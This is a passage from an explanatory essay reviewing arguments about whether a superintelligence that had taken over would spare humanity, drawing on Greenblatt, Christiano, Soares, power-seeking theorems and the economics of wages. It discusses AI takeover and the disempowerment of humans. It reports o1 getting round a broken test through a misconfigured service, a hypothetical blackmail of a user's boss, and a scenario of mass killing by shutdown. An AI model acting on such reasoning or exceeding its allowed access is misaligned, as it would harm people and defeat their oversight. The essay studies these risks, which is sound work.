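Leaving humans alive would mainly delay a superintelligence's expansion. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Giving up Earth's materials would matter much less, because Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass and the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in this galaxy. But while all the factories are still on Earth, industry may have to grow more slowly to keep the planet habitable, which would delay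 every later stage of expansion. During that delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies permanently out of reach.

Greenblatt does not derive his figure, but a rough calculation supports it. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. In percentage terms, volume shrinks three times as fast as distance, so a year's delay reduces the reachable volume by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay reduces it by about one part in 66 billion.

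Christiano's guesses are similar. He thinks an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, and that the delay from sparing them would be closer to a month than a year. He adds that people who share MIRI's view of how AI will develop should expect a delay of only hours or days.

Suppose preserving Earth means giving up a billionth of everything the system could have. An indifferent system would have no reason to give up even that much. But if the system values human survival as much as a millionth of everything it could have, then survival is worth a thousand times what it gives up. So Soares and Christiano can agree that an indifferent superintelligence would probably kill people, yet disagree about humanity's chances because they disagree about whether the system would have some small motive to spare people.

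A system that was willing to devote only a hundred-billionth of its resources to human survival could keep digital copies of people but perhaps not preserve the planet. Greenblatt counts copying people without their consent as killing them, unless they would be fine with it on reflection.

The cost could also be much higher than these figures suggest, because they apply to an extraordinarily patient system. Greenblatt says a tiny motive could fail if the system lost much more than one part in a million by waiting a month. An investor who discounts the future at an ordinary 3% a year loses about 0.25% of an investment's value by waiting a month, 2,500 times as much. A superintelligence with similar impatience would need a much stronger reason to wait. However, Greenblatt notes that an impatient system would also be less interested in a takeover whose benefits come late, and more willing to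 accept a deal from humans.

Competition between AI systems could also make it riskier for any one of them to spare humans. If two rivals each double their industrial capacity every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with half the capacity of the other. The delay makes almost no difference to the AI systems as a group, but the one that paused could lose a war because of it. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

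Even without a rival, a takeover increases what a system would lose by sparing people. If killing them would raise its chance of success from 98% to 99%, sparing them would sacrifice a hundredth of everything it hopes to gain, which is ten million times the estimated loss from preserving Earth. Greenblatt therefore thinks that a tiny motive to spare people would do little to prevent killings during a takeover. He says a system might also neglect a very small priority, as human organisations usually do, but he thinks this is unlikely.

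### Would the system expand at all?

Leaving humans alive has these drawbacks for a superintelligence only if it keeps acquiring resources. One that stopped at a few gigawatts of power might leave Earth alone even if it did not care about it.

Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect expansion. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. One ambitious system would be enough for expansion. Greenblatt agrees that industry would grow fast even if only some powerful AI systems wanted it to, unless the systems coordinated to prevent this or the others fought the ones that wanted growth. Yudkowsky also doubts that modest goals would stay modest. The easiest plan for a lazy system might be to build an ambitious successor, and a system with a hundred goals would keep seeking energy if more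 energy always helped with just one of them.

His main evidence is an incident involving an early version of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI had asked it to break into a program as a security test, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model found a misconfigured service, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy print the secret text that counted as success. The incident is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence of expansion, because OpenAI's account does not describe the model acquiring anything it did not need for the test. Persistence would lead a system to build a Dyson sphere only if more resources always helped it pursue its objective.

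### The power-seeking theorems

In 2021, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that seeking power is useful for most goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates their main results and argues that they do not support fears of catastrophe.

In Turner's model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A state's power is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

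Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best plan that starts in state s, and E is the average over possible rewards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns only the future. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

According to Theorem 1, if state A offers more options than state B, A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions. "More options" means that everything the agent could do from B has a counterpart among the things it could do from A. "Most" means that if we shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, A has more power than B in at least as many shuffles as B has more power than A. According to Theorem 2, moving to A also tends to be the best action, provided the agent has no other way to reach either set of options.

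For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in state A or state B. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is best in the other four. If there were 99 states to settle in instead of two, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the possible orders.

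This result concerns the best plans for shuffled rewards. It does not establish which rewards training will produce, and its model contains no humans for the agent to harm. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that an agent with more power in their sense is only better placed to achieve its goal, and that goal could be to save whales.

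Thorstad also shows how much depends on the way the model counts options. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep in different ways and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Theorem 2 implies that most agents would go there. Either engineers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all the ways of counting sheep as one outcome. If the latter is true, he argues, we can infer little about whether an agent would avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

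Another problem with the shuffling is that training does not set an AI's values that way, just as Thorstad's upbringing did not set his that way. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Most shuffles of his values would make him a criminal, but listing a hundred more crimes he could commit would not make him more likely to hurt her.

### How far an indifferent system would go

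Thorstad's broader objection is that a reason to want something is not a reason to pursue it no matter what it takes. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. This is a good objection to the prediction that AI systems will generally seize power. It helps less if we assume the system is indifferent to humans, because it would then have no concern for the people it harmed. An indifferent system might still have other reasons to stop short of total power, such as the risk or the resources required.

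The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had already argued that an agent with randomly chosen goals would have only a bias towards certain choices. As Thorstad reports, Gallow accepts that agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that this favours disempowering humans, since a world with fewer agents to interact with might offer fewer options.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and have randomly generated goals. An agent's position determines which *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the additional lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to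 choose that position. Survival usually beats death by this standard, because a living agent can roughly match the results of being dead by doing nothing.

But real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover them all. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can either rule out one, leaving the others equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. Outcomes the agent likes are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. An easily pleased agent that likes every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 5/6 from raising one it likes. A fussy agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/3 from ruling out another and 1/2 from raising its favourite. We cannot say which option gives an agent more of the power it would want unless we know which kind of agent it is.

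Tarsney concludes that the convergence thesis may predict little in a world like the present one, where many parties hold power and seizing it is risky. It predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. The clearest example of such an agent is a superintelligence with no equals. Most agents that maximise expected utility would want near-absolute power unless their prospects were already excellent or they would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that one agent's gain in power must always be another's loss.

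*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to Gallow differently. It derives, without assuming any distribution over goals, that humans' ability to override a system is a disadvantage to that system whatever its goal. It accepts Gallow's point that knowing the direction of this effect but not its size establishes an incentive but doesn't predict what the system will do.

If a secure superintelligence would gain only a billionth of its resources by killing people, its instrumental reason to kill them is very weak, and almost any reason to spare them would outweigh it. A totally indifferent superintelligence would have no reason to spare them, so even the weak one could be enough. The incentive to disempower people before they can interfere could be far stronger, because the system would lose nearly everything if it failed.

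### Machines without evolved drives

Another objection is that AI has no urge to expand because it did not evolve. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that living things want to survive and dominate because they must constantly maintain their own bodies, and because natural selection eliminated those that competed badly. Developers and users select AI systems for usefulness instead, which if anything makes the systems submissive. If a data centre loses power, Heylighen says, the AI stops and does nothing to restore the supply.

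This is a good reason not to expect an AI to crave status like a Roman emperor, but instrumental convergence does not require cravings. Tarsney's results require only that an agent prefers some outcomes to others and chooses accordingly. Yudkowsky's example is Stockfish, a chess program that has no emotions but still fights for every pawn because pawns help it win.

Heylighen also argues that a pure maximiser could not work. With about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns, a chess game could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, far too many to check, and the real world has even more possibilities. An intelligent system therefore needs values to judge what is relevant, and he thinks language models absorb theirs from human writing along with their knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, and that instrumental convergence is ruled out because a realistic utility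 function is impossible to compute. Yet the chess program Stockfish faces the same number of possibilities and beats every human player. It uses shortcuts to recognise promising positions, and a system with almost any large goal could use the shortcut "more resources usually help".

His point about human writing is stronger, but it bears on whether a system would be indifferent in the first place. A language model will almost never complete "Killing innocent people is" with approval, and a superintelligence developed from such a model might keep some of that disapproval as a motive. Heylighen does not think this makes models safe by default in every task. He worries that one might try to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on further training to prevent this.

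## Whether humans would be useful to a superintelligence

If killing people would gain a secure superintelligence only about a billionth more resources, people would not have to be very useful for it to keep them alive. The most familiar thing they could offer is work.

### Comparative advantage

People who doubt that machines will make human work worthless often appeal to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose that in a day a machine can make 100 solar panels or do 20 repairs, while a person can make 1 panel or do 4 repairs. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to do one repair it could have made 5 panels, while a person could have made only a quarter of a panel in the time they take to do one.

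Suppose four repairs need doing. If the machine does them, it loses a fifth of a day, in which it could have made 20 panels. If it pays a person 8 panels to do them, it ends up 12 panels ahead, and she gets 8 panels for a day in which she could have made only one. Any wage between 1 and 20 panels leaves both better off.

This doesn't guarantee that she can live on 20 panels a day. If the land that grows her food could earn 30 panels a day in another use, her food will cost at least that much, and she will starve even though both sides gain from every trade. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He thinks people will always be able to find some job, but perhaps not one that pays enough to buy food.

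The example also treats the machine's time as scarce. A superintelligence could build a second machine to do the repairs, and would then never pay a person more than that machine costs to build and run. Employing people also brings supervision, delays and mistakes. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares this to a toddler offering to cook your dinner with $77 of ingredients. There is already some evidence that human help can make results worse. According to *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, teams of humans and AI play chess worse than AI alone, and doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself.

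*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* is mainly about a different assumption, that each party is free to refuse a trade. In Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine only if each does better than it would alone. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have divided the work efficiently, but what the Portuguese gained would have depended on what he wanted for them. A superintelligence that could take people's land and command their labour would not need to trade with them, unless property and contracts somehow still bound it.

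### The ceiling on wages

In a competitive market, a wage cannot stay above the cost of having a machine do the same work, because employers would switch to the machine. The invented figures below show how this could become a problem even if the cost of living falls a lot.

| Stage | Machine's cost for a day of human work (the highest wage) | Cost of keeping a person alive for a day |
|---|---|---|
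| Early | $200 | $20 |
| Later | $25 | $10 |
| Later still | $2 | $5 |

At the last stage, food and shelter cost a quarter of what they did at first, but a person can no longer earn enough to buy them. In a human-only economy, workers would starve until labour became scarce and wages rose again. Barnett points out that machines would prevent this recovery, because they would replace the lost workers and could do so for as little as the cost of their energy.

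His reason for expecting the last stage is that some resources, such as land, do not grow with investment. Suppose output depends on labour L, capital K and land W as follows:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, and machines that can do any job count as labour. If L and K both double while A and W stay the same, wages fall by a factor of 2ᶜ. With an invented value of 0.1 for c, each doubling lowers wages by about 7%, and twenty doublings lower them by three quarters.

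Better technology could outweigh this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI arrives. But he doubts it could do so forever, since productivity growth of even 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. He guesses that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He also stresses that low wages need not mean low welfare, because people could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

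### "We would not be missed"

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models long-run wages. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can replicate every kind of valuable work, with robots for the physical parts, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

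Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which need not. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks. Literature and hospitality may be supplementary, even though people value them.

He finds that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Comparative advantage would not permanently reserve one bottleneck, such as farming, for people while machines did the rest, because the machines' output would keep growing while the number of farmers limited the food supply. Eventually it would be worth putting some of the computing into farming. People could still farm, but the cost of using machines would then set the price of their work.

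If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + C)

where Q is the total supply of computing, C is the amount it would take to replicate all human work, and A is now the output from each unit of computing. A worker earns A times the computing that would replace her. Wages therefore stop rising while Q and the economy continue to grow, and labour's share of income, at most C / (Q + C), shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computing the economy might eventually have. With eight billion people, labour's share would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

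The wage ceiling also applies to supplementary work. People who do it earn less than the machines would cost, which is why nobody automates it. Fortune (2026) reported this as a finding that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo writes only that much of today's work may never be automated.

Even that would be little comfort if a superintelligence owned the economy. Restrepo's measure of output includes whatever buyers value, such as live music. A superintelligence with no interest in music would not pay for a concert, so musicians would depend on other people still having money to spend.

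Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to. If that were more than they now earn outside, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange work to maximise output, so the workers must earn at least as much outside as they did before. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for land or energy. Restrepo replies that wages and income from land together would still rise, and that people own the land. People might no longer own it after a takeover.

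He observes that today's economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working, but that in his AGI economy "we would not be missed".

### Economists who disagree

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, accept much of Restrepo's framework but are less sure that workers would gain. His comparison starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's is already partly automated. Wages have also tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They worry that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay workers less than they add to output. They also doubt that computing can replace athletes, since spectators care that a human being is struggling. But the athlete's usefulness, like the musician's, depends on there being such spectators.

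They also think full automation could be slow. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already perform. It found that human labour would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This may give people more time, but it doesn't change the final outcome in Restrepo's model.

The economist Phil Trammell argues that theory alone does not tell us whether full automation would lower wages. By full automation he means that machines can produce everything people consume without human help, and more cheaply than human labour does now. The outcome depends on how closely machines substitute for people and on what happens to output when labour and capital both double:

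| If labour and capital double, output | Wages if machines are imperfect substitutes | Wages if machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| Doubles | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| More than doubles | Rise | Rise |

In one of his examples, output is (√K + √L)² without the technology terms. With one worker and 100 units of capital, the wage is 11 and labour's share is 9%. With 10,000 units of capital, the share falls to 1%, but the wage rises to 101.

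This example has only one kind of capital. Trammell shows that wages can fall towards zero if machines that work alone improve much faster than the tools people use, because investors move their money from the tools to the machines. He thinks doubling inputs would roughly double output under conditions close to today's. An economy that had filled the planet with factories would be very far from those conditions, and a superintelligence would be close to a perfect substitute for people in most work. Both bring the economy closer to the case in the table where wages fall.

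Two papers from 2026 are more optimistic about wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise wages there. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. In the baseline of a model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10% more AI raises the wage but lowers labour's share by about 1%. These results are good evidence that wages don't necessarily fall when labour's share does. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Autor and Kausik's result implies that wages fall once labour's share drops below the wage-maximising level, and in Restrepo's model the share goes to zero.

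### What happened to horses

Horses survived several rounds of automation before they lost their jobs. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how a horse could pull fifty times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, yet demand for horses in England held up because people shipped far more goods. Railways then replaced the coaches that competed with them directly. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches ran every day in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833. But goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Cars and tractors could eventually do nearly everything a horse did, and by 1960 the US horse population was 85% below its peak.

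The horses still had a comparative advantage when tractors replaced them. In the essay's example, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. But once those 10 ton-miles bring in less than the horse's upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but not by enough to save them.

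*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) responds to readers who objected to Tabarrok's earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, by comparing people to the horses that engines replaced. He argues that AI is not as close a substitute for people as engines were for horses, that people, unlike horses, can use better tools, and that people own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things other people make.

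The claim about substitutes is the weakest of these for a superintelligence. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, so a farmer then could have made the same claim about tractors. Better tools help people only if someone keeps investing in tools for them. Ownership is the most important difference, because a person with shares and land can live well without a wage. It protects people in the government example as long as they control the system, but not from a system that has taken over and ignores property rights.

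The comparison can also mislead about how the horses disappeared, because a population can shrink enormously without a massacre if nobody replaces those who die. *Learning more from horse employment history* cites figures from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) showing that only 6% of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Many farmers kept their old animals out of affection. Unlike horses, which relied on their owners to breed them, people can decide to have children, at least while they can feed them.

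### A workforce in reserve

People might also be useful as a backup. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist who expects AGI to wipe out humanity, thinks the one realistic way for people to survive is as caretakers. A solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could disable electronics everywhere, including any number of backup robots, while leaving human bodies largely unharmed, and people are good at improvising repairs.

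The essay concedes that a superintelligence would not need such caretakers, because it could almost certainly build something better. It would need people much more at the beginning, because they currently mine the metals, build the power stations and replace the broken chips. If it killed them all before it had robots for this work, it would soon stop running. This dependence gives it a reason to wait, but also to build the robots.

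A reserve would not have to be large. To use invented figures again, a system that kept a thousand people at each of a thousand sites would employ a million people, or about one in every 8,000 alive today. The essayist A. Nobody expects it to keep the population to a minimum and control reproduction, since each extra person uses resources and might rebel. But the essay also argues that the system would keep its caretakers comfortable, because contented people with no other source of food and security would have strong reason to repair it. This arrangement would preserve the welfare of very few people, and they would have no say in it.

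A superintelligence might keep humans so that they could repair it after a disaster, but people who depended on it for everything might not survive a blackout long enough to restore the power. Those who could manage without it could make the repairs, but they could also decide to leave it switched off.

### People as a source of information

A superintelligence might keep people because it finds them interesting. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a preference for simplicity would love humans because they are good at simplifying things. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page on the book's website, criticises Elon Musk's company xAI for what it describes as a similar plan. According to the page, xAI would build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, and people would be safe because they produce truths and inspire curiosity.

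The critics test this reasoning by replacing truth with symmetry. Humans are symmetrical and make symmetrical things, such as car wheels, but a machine that valued symmetry could rearrange the same atoms into much more symmetrical objects. Even if it ranked humans as the most symmetrical things of all, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the clones using few resources. Similarly, a machine that sought as many truths as possible could build better scientists than humans, and one that valued beauty would have little reason to leave people free to build ugly things such as car parks.

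This argument is convincing if the system wants as much as possible of some general quality, but less so if it wants information about humans in particular. Nobody can rerun the history of life on Earth, so a system that does not know what it will want to study later has a reason not to destroy the evidence.

However, a superintelligence that wanted to study humans might not need to keep any alive. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* suggests that it could preserve human brains, or a file of how their atoms were arranged. If it needed living subjects, it might not need many. To estimate the share of a population that holds some opinion to within one percentage point, a pollster needs a random sample of about 10,000 people, whether the population is thirty million or eight billion. Studying whole societies would take more people, but perhaps still not all of them.

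The best argument that a superintelligence studying humans would leave them free is that captivity changes behaviour. A system that wanted to observe normal human life would have to leave people alone, as ecologists do with animals in a nature reserve. But ecologists who study a drought do not usually bring water, and a system that was only curious about people might watch a famine without intervening.

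### Bees, servants and livestock

Bees offer a more hopeful model, because humans could destroy them but protect them for pollination. A superintelligence might likewise find that people provide something it would rather not replace. It might also find more uses for us than we have found for other species. We could employ ants to search narrow spaces if we could explain the job and agree on a payment, and a superintelligence would have no trouble explaining a job to us. Benzell and Fradkin suggest in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that Restrepo's paper can be read as a formal version of this idea, since even a superintelligence has to give up one use of its resources for another.

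People protect bees partly because they have no cheap way to pollinate crops without them. A superintelligence would, by definition, be much better than people at finding substitutes. Its ability would make cooperating with humans easier, but would also make humans easier to replace. Humans do leave most species alone, but most species do not live on land that anyone wants to build on. If a superintelligence wanted to fill the planet with factories, people would be more like the species that lived in rainforests that humans cleared.

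The biophysicist Stock argues in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, that people already serve AI so well that it has no reason to get rid of them. He says they are "pretty cheap too", and that they build its server farms and power stations, mine its rare earths and connect it to their weapons, often working late into the night.

His examples show that AI currently depends on people. But people do this work because companies pay them and customers want the results, and they might stop if they learned they were working for a machine with different goals. The work also includes making robots that can replace them. Stock, who does not expect doom, describes in the same extract how a superintelligence could exploit this. It would wait a century while people trained robots to do everything humans do, then switch itself off without warning. Within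 months, 95% of people would be dead, and it would restart to deal with the rest.

Even a lasting need for human labour would not protect everyone. A system that needs engineers has no direct use for their elderly parents, or for children if it can get new engineers some other way. The engineers could refuse to work unless their families were protected, but this would succeed only if they could organise and the system could not force them to work.

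Being needed also doesn't ensure good treatment. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* points out that people still have no more efficient way to make eggs than hens, and that factory farms keep hens in miserable conditions because that is cheapest. Farmers have bred some meat chickens with breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Hens can't withhold their eggs to get better conditions, and the pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about them.

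## Whether a superintelligence would care about humans at least a little

A superintelligence that had no use for people might still keep them alive because it cared about them. It would not have to care much, since a patient and secure system would probably give up only about a billionth of its eventual resources by sparing Earth. Christiano and Soares have argued at length about whether to expect even that much care. Their disagreement explains much of why some people expect extinction while others expect a takeover with survivors.

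### How rare is kindness?

Christiano notes that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, care a little about what weaker creatures want. They kill cows for food but would not kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit, and he thinks humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of whatever weak beings exist. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Such an AI would be a million times less kind than humans, and he sees no good reason for that confidence.

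A creature that gives away a trillionth of what it has loses almost nothing, so natural selection barely acts on kindness this slight. Whether a mind ends up slightly kind therefore depends mostly on accidents of how it formed, and a mind with many unrelated motives has many chances to include a kind one. If a mind had a thousand independent motives, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be about 63%. If all thousand came from a single source, the chance could be as low as one in a thousand.

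AI training also has some features that favour kindness. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, much of which is kind, and then reward them for behaviour that people like. Humans did not evolve under any similar pressure to be kind to cows. Christiano concludes that we have about as much reason to expect kindness from AI training as we would have had to expect it from human evolution. This seems fair, although the rewards could also produce a system that only appears kind.

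He accepts one argument on the other side. Evolution shaped human motives before people were clever enough to work out when kindness would benefit them, whereas developers keep training their systems as the systems become more intelligent. If the training includes enough cases in which kindness is a serious handicap, he expects kindness to disappear eventually. He could accept a probability of about 50%, or somewhat less, that AI is slightly kind, but he thinks a probability near zero is absurd.

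Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from an unusual history. Our ancestors survived by trading favours but could not keep exact accounts of who owed what or who was related to whom, so they evolved a more general warmth towards the people around them. They also understood other people by imagining themselves in those people's place. Later, religion and the belief in objective morality extended this concern to strangers. A machine could keep exact accounts and predict people without feeling anything for them.

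Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look less rare. Suppose there are ten causes, each with an even chance of arising in some other kind of mind. Only one mind in 1,024 will be kind if kindness requires all ten, but all except one in 1,024 will be if any one cause is enough. Christiano thinks the causes simply add up, which is closer to the second case, but we can't tell which case is right from a single kind species. This uncertainty makes it risky to rely on AI being kind, but it also supports his narrower claim that nobody should be nearly certain it won't be.

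### Kindness that goes wrong

Soares grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people alive today might well enjoy their future. He doubts that it would find the right way. An AI might grant every wish, and then only the most careful people would survive. It might go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after long reflection, and these can be very different. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

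Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it on helping fish become creatures that understand friendship. An AI with a faint interest in people might similarly prefer something close to people over existing people.

Christiano thinks this misrepresents how helping usually works. Someone who wants to help a creature, and learns that it sees the proposed help as no better than murder, will normally try something else. He thinks some utilitarians might carry on regardless, but that they are unusual. Soares answered that the harm could come gradually. People might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start, as teenagers might if they could commit themselves for life to their current philosophy. However, the exchange moved Soares somewhat towards the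 view that an AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

An AI's concern for humans might resemble the human wish to preserve nature, which is real but selective. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that people campaign for pandas while unattractive species such as the giant earwig die out unnoticed. Many people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Screwworm larvae eat the flesh of living animals, and people with advanced enough technology might alter the species to stop this. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise alter them, for example by removing loneliness or music from their lives.

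Oliver Habryka expects the idea of kindness to change as a mind learns more. People who stopped believing in gods also stopped caring about what the gods wanted, and they did not feel that they had become crueller. A superintelligence might come to regard "what humans want" as an equally confused idea. Greenblatt finds this implausible as a prediction about people. He thinks most people would still want to preserve existing beings that wished to live. Neither has much evidence about how an AI would reflect.

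### If ants had trained humans

Even a system wholly devoted to people might not know what to do for them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve their interests. He presents the results as a series of short memoirs by the humans.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters, because ants can understand these tasks. The humans never study disease, so they can't help when a disease starts killing the ants. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants before they can be killed. The ants can't object, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

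Rules that might prevent this also prevent the humans from helping. If the humans may only give the ants information, they can report where food is but cannot explain a deadly fungus. If they may only do things that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug. In a later memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred. The humans take over other planets to protect the hill, while the ants never learn what a planet is and stay on Earth.

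In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some would like to travel at near light speed to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

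These humans care about ants far more than slightly, so more care would not solve the problem. But unlike ants, we can say that we don't want to die, and a superintelligence could understand us, which helps Christiano's argument. The thought experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about how people would live than about whether they would survive. Conitzer also considers that AI may surpass people by much less than people surpass ants. In that case, we might be able to judge its plans after enough study, but he does not see why anyone would be confident of this.

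### Greenblatt's estimate

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tries to quantify this. His estimates assume that an AI takeover has happened, and he warns that they are rough guesses about a very speculative subject.

He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a chance of roughly 70% that a small motive exists and is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, to which the systems would devote more than a thousandth of their resources. That would probably overcome most of the obstacles to keeping humans alive, so he lowers the chance that the motive would not be enough from 20% to about 15%. He then makes a small allowance for systems that don't want to expand quickly.

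This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. He considers two other causes of death:

| Cause of death | How many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
| AI that wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

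Together, these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. This adds roughly another 25 percentage points, so he expects about half of all living people to die after a takeover.

When a reader asked about the 85% figure, Greenblatt said there was roughly a 50% chance that AI would be kind in the necessary way, and that much of his optimism came from the possibility that outsiders would reward it for sparing people. If we ignore these outsiders, the same calculation gives only a 40% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Someone who finds the outsiders far-fetched should therefore expect many more deaths than Greenblatt does.

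### Why a small motive might fail

Greenblatt's 20% includes the chance that a system is too impatient to delay its expansion for people, or that it never gets round to protecting them. He thinks such neglect is unlikely, partly because a system in the middle of a vast industrial expansion may handle small matters better than a human organisation would.

Races between AI systems are a more serious danger. If many systems compete for resources and build their own successors, those that spend the least on anything else will tend to grow fastest. How quickly this eliminates kindness depends on how much kindness slows a system down. A system that gives up a trillionth of its growth in every generation will be only about a billionth smaller after a thousand generations than a rival that gives up nothing. But if protecting people leaves it 10% further behind in every generation, it will be about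 half a percent of its rival's size after 50 generations.

Greenblatt accepts that protecting people could set a system back this much in an all-out race, but he does not think competition has to select against kindness itself. A kind system that wants power in the long run can do whatever the race requires and act on its kindness afterwards. He is also fairly optimistic that the systems would reach an agreement before the heat from their factories killed everyone. However, people might not survive until the race is over, even if the system stays kind.

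### Critics of the estimate

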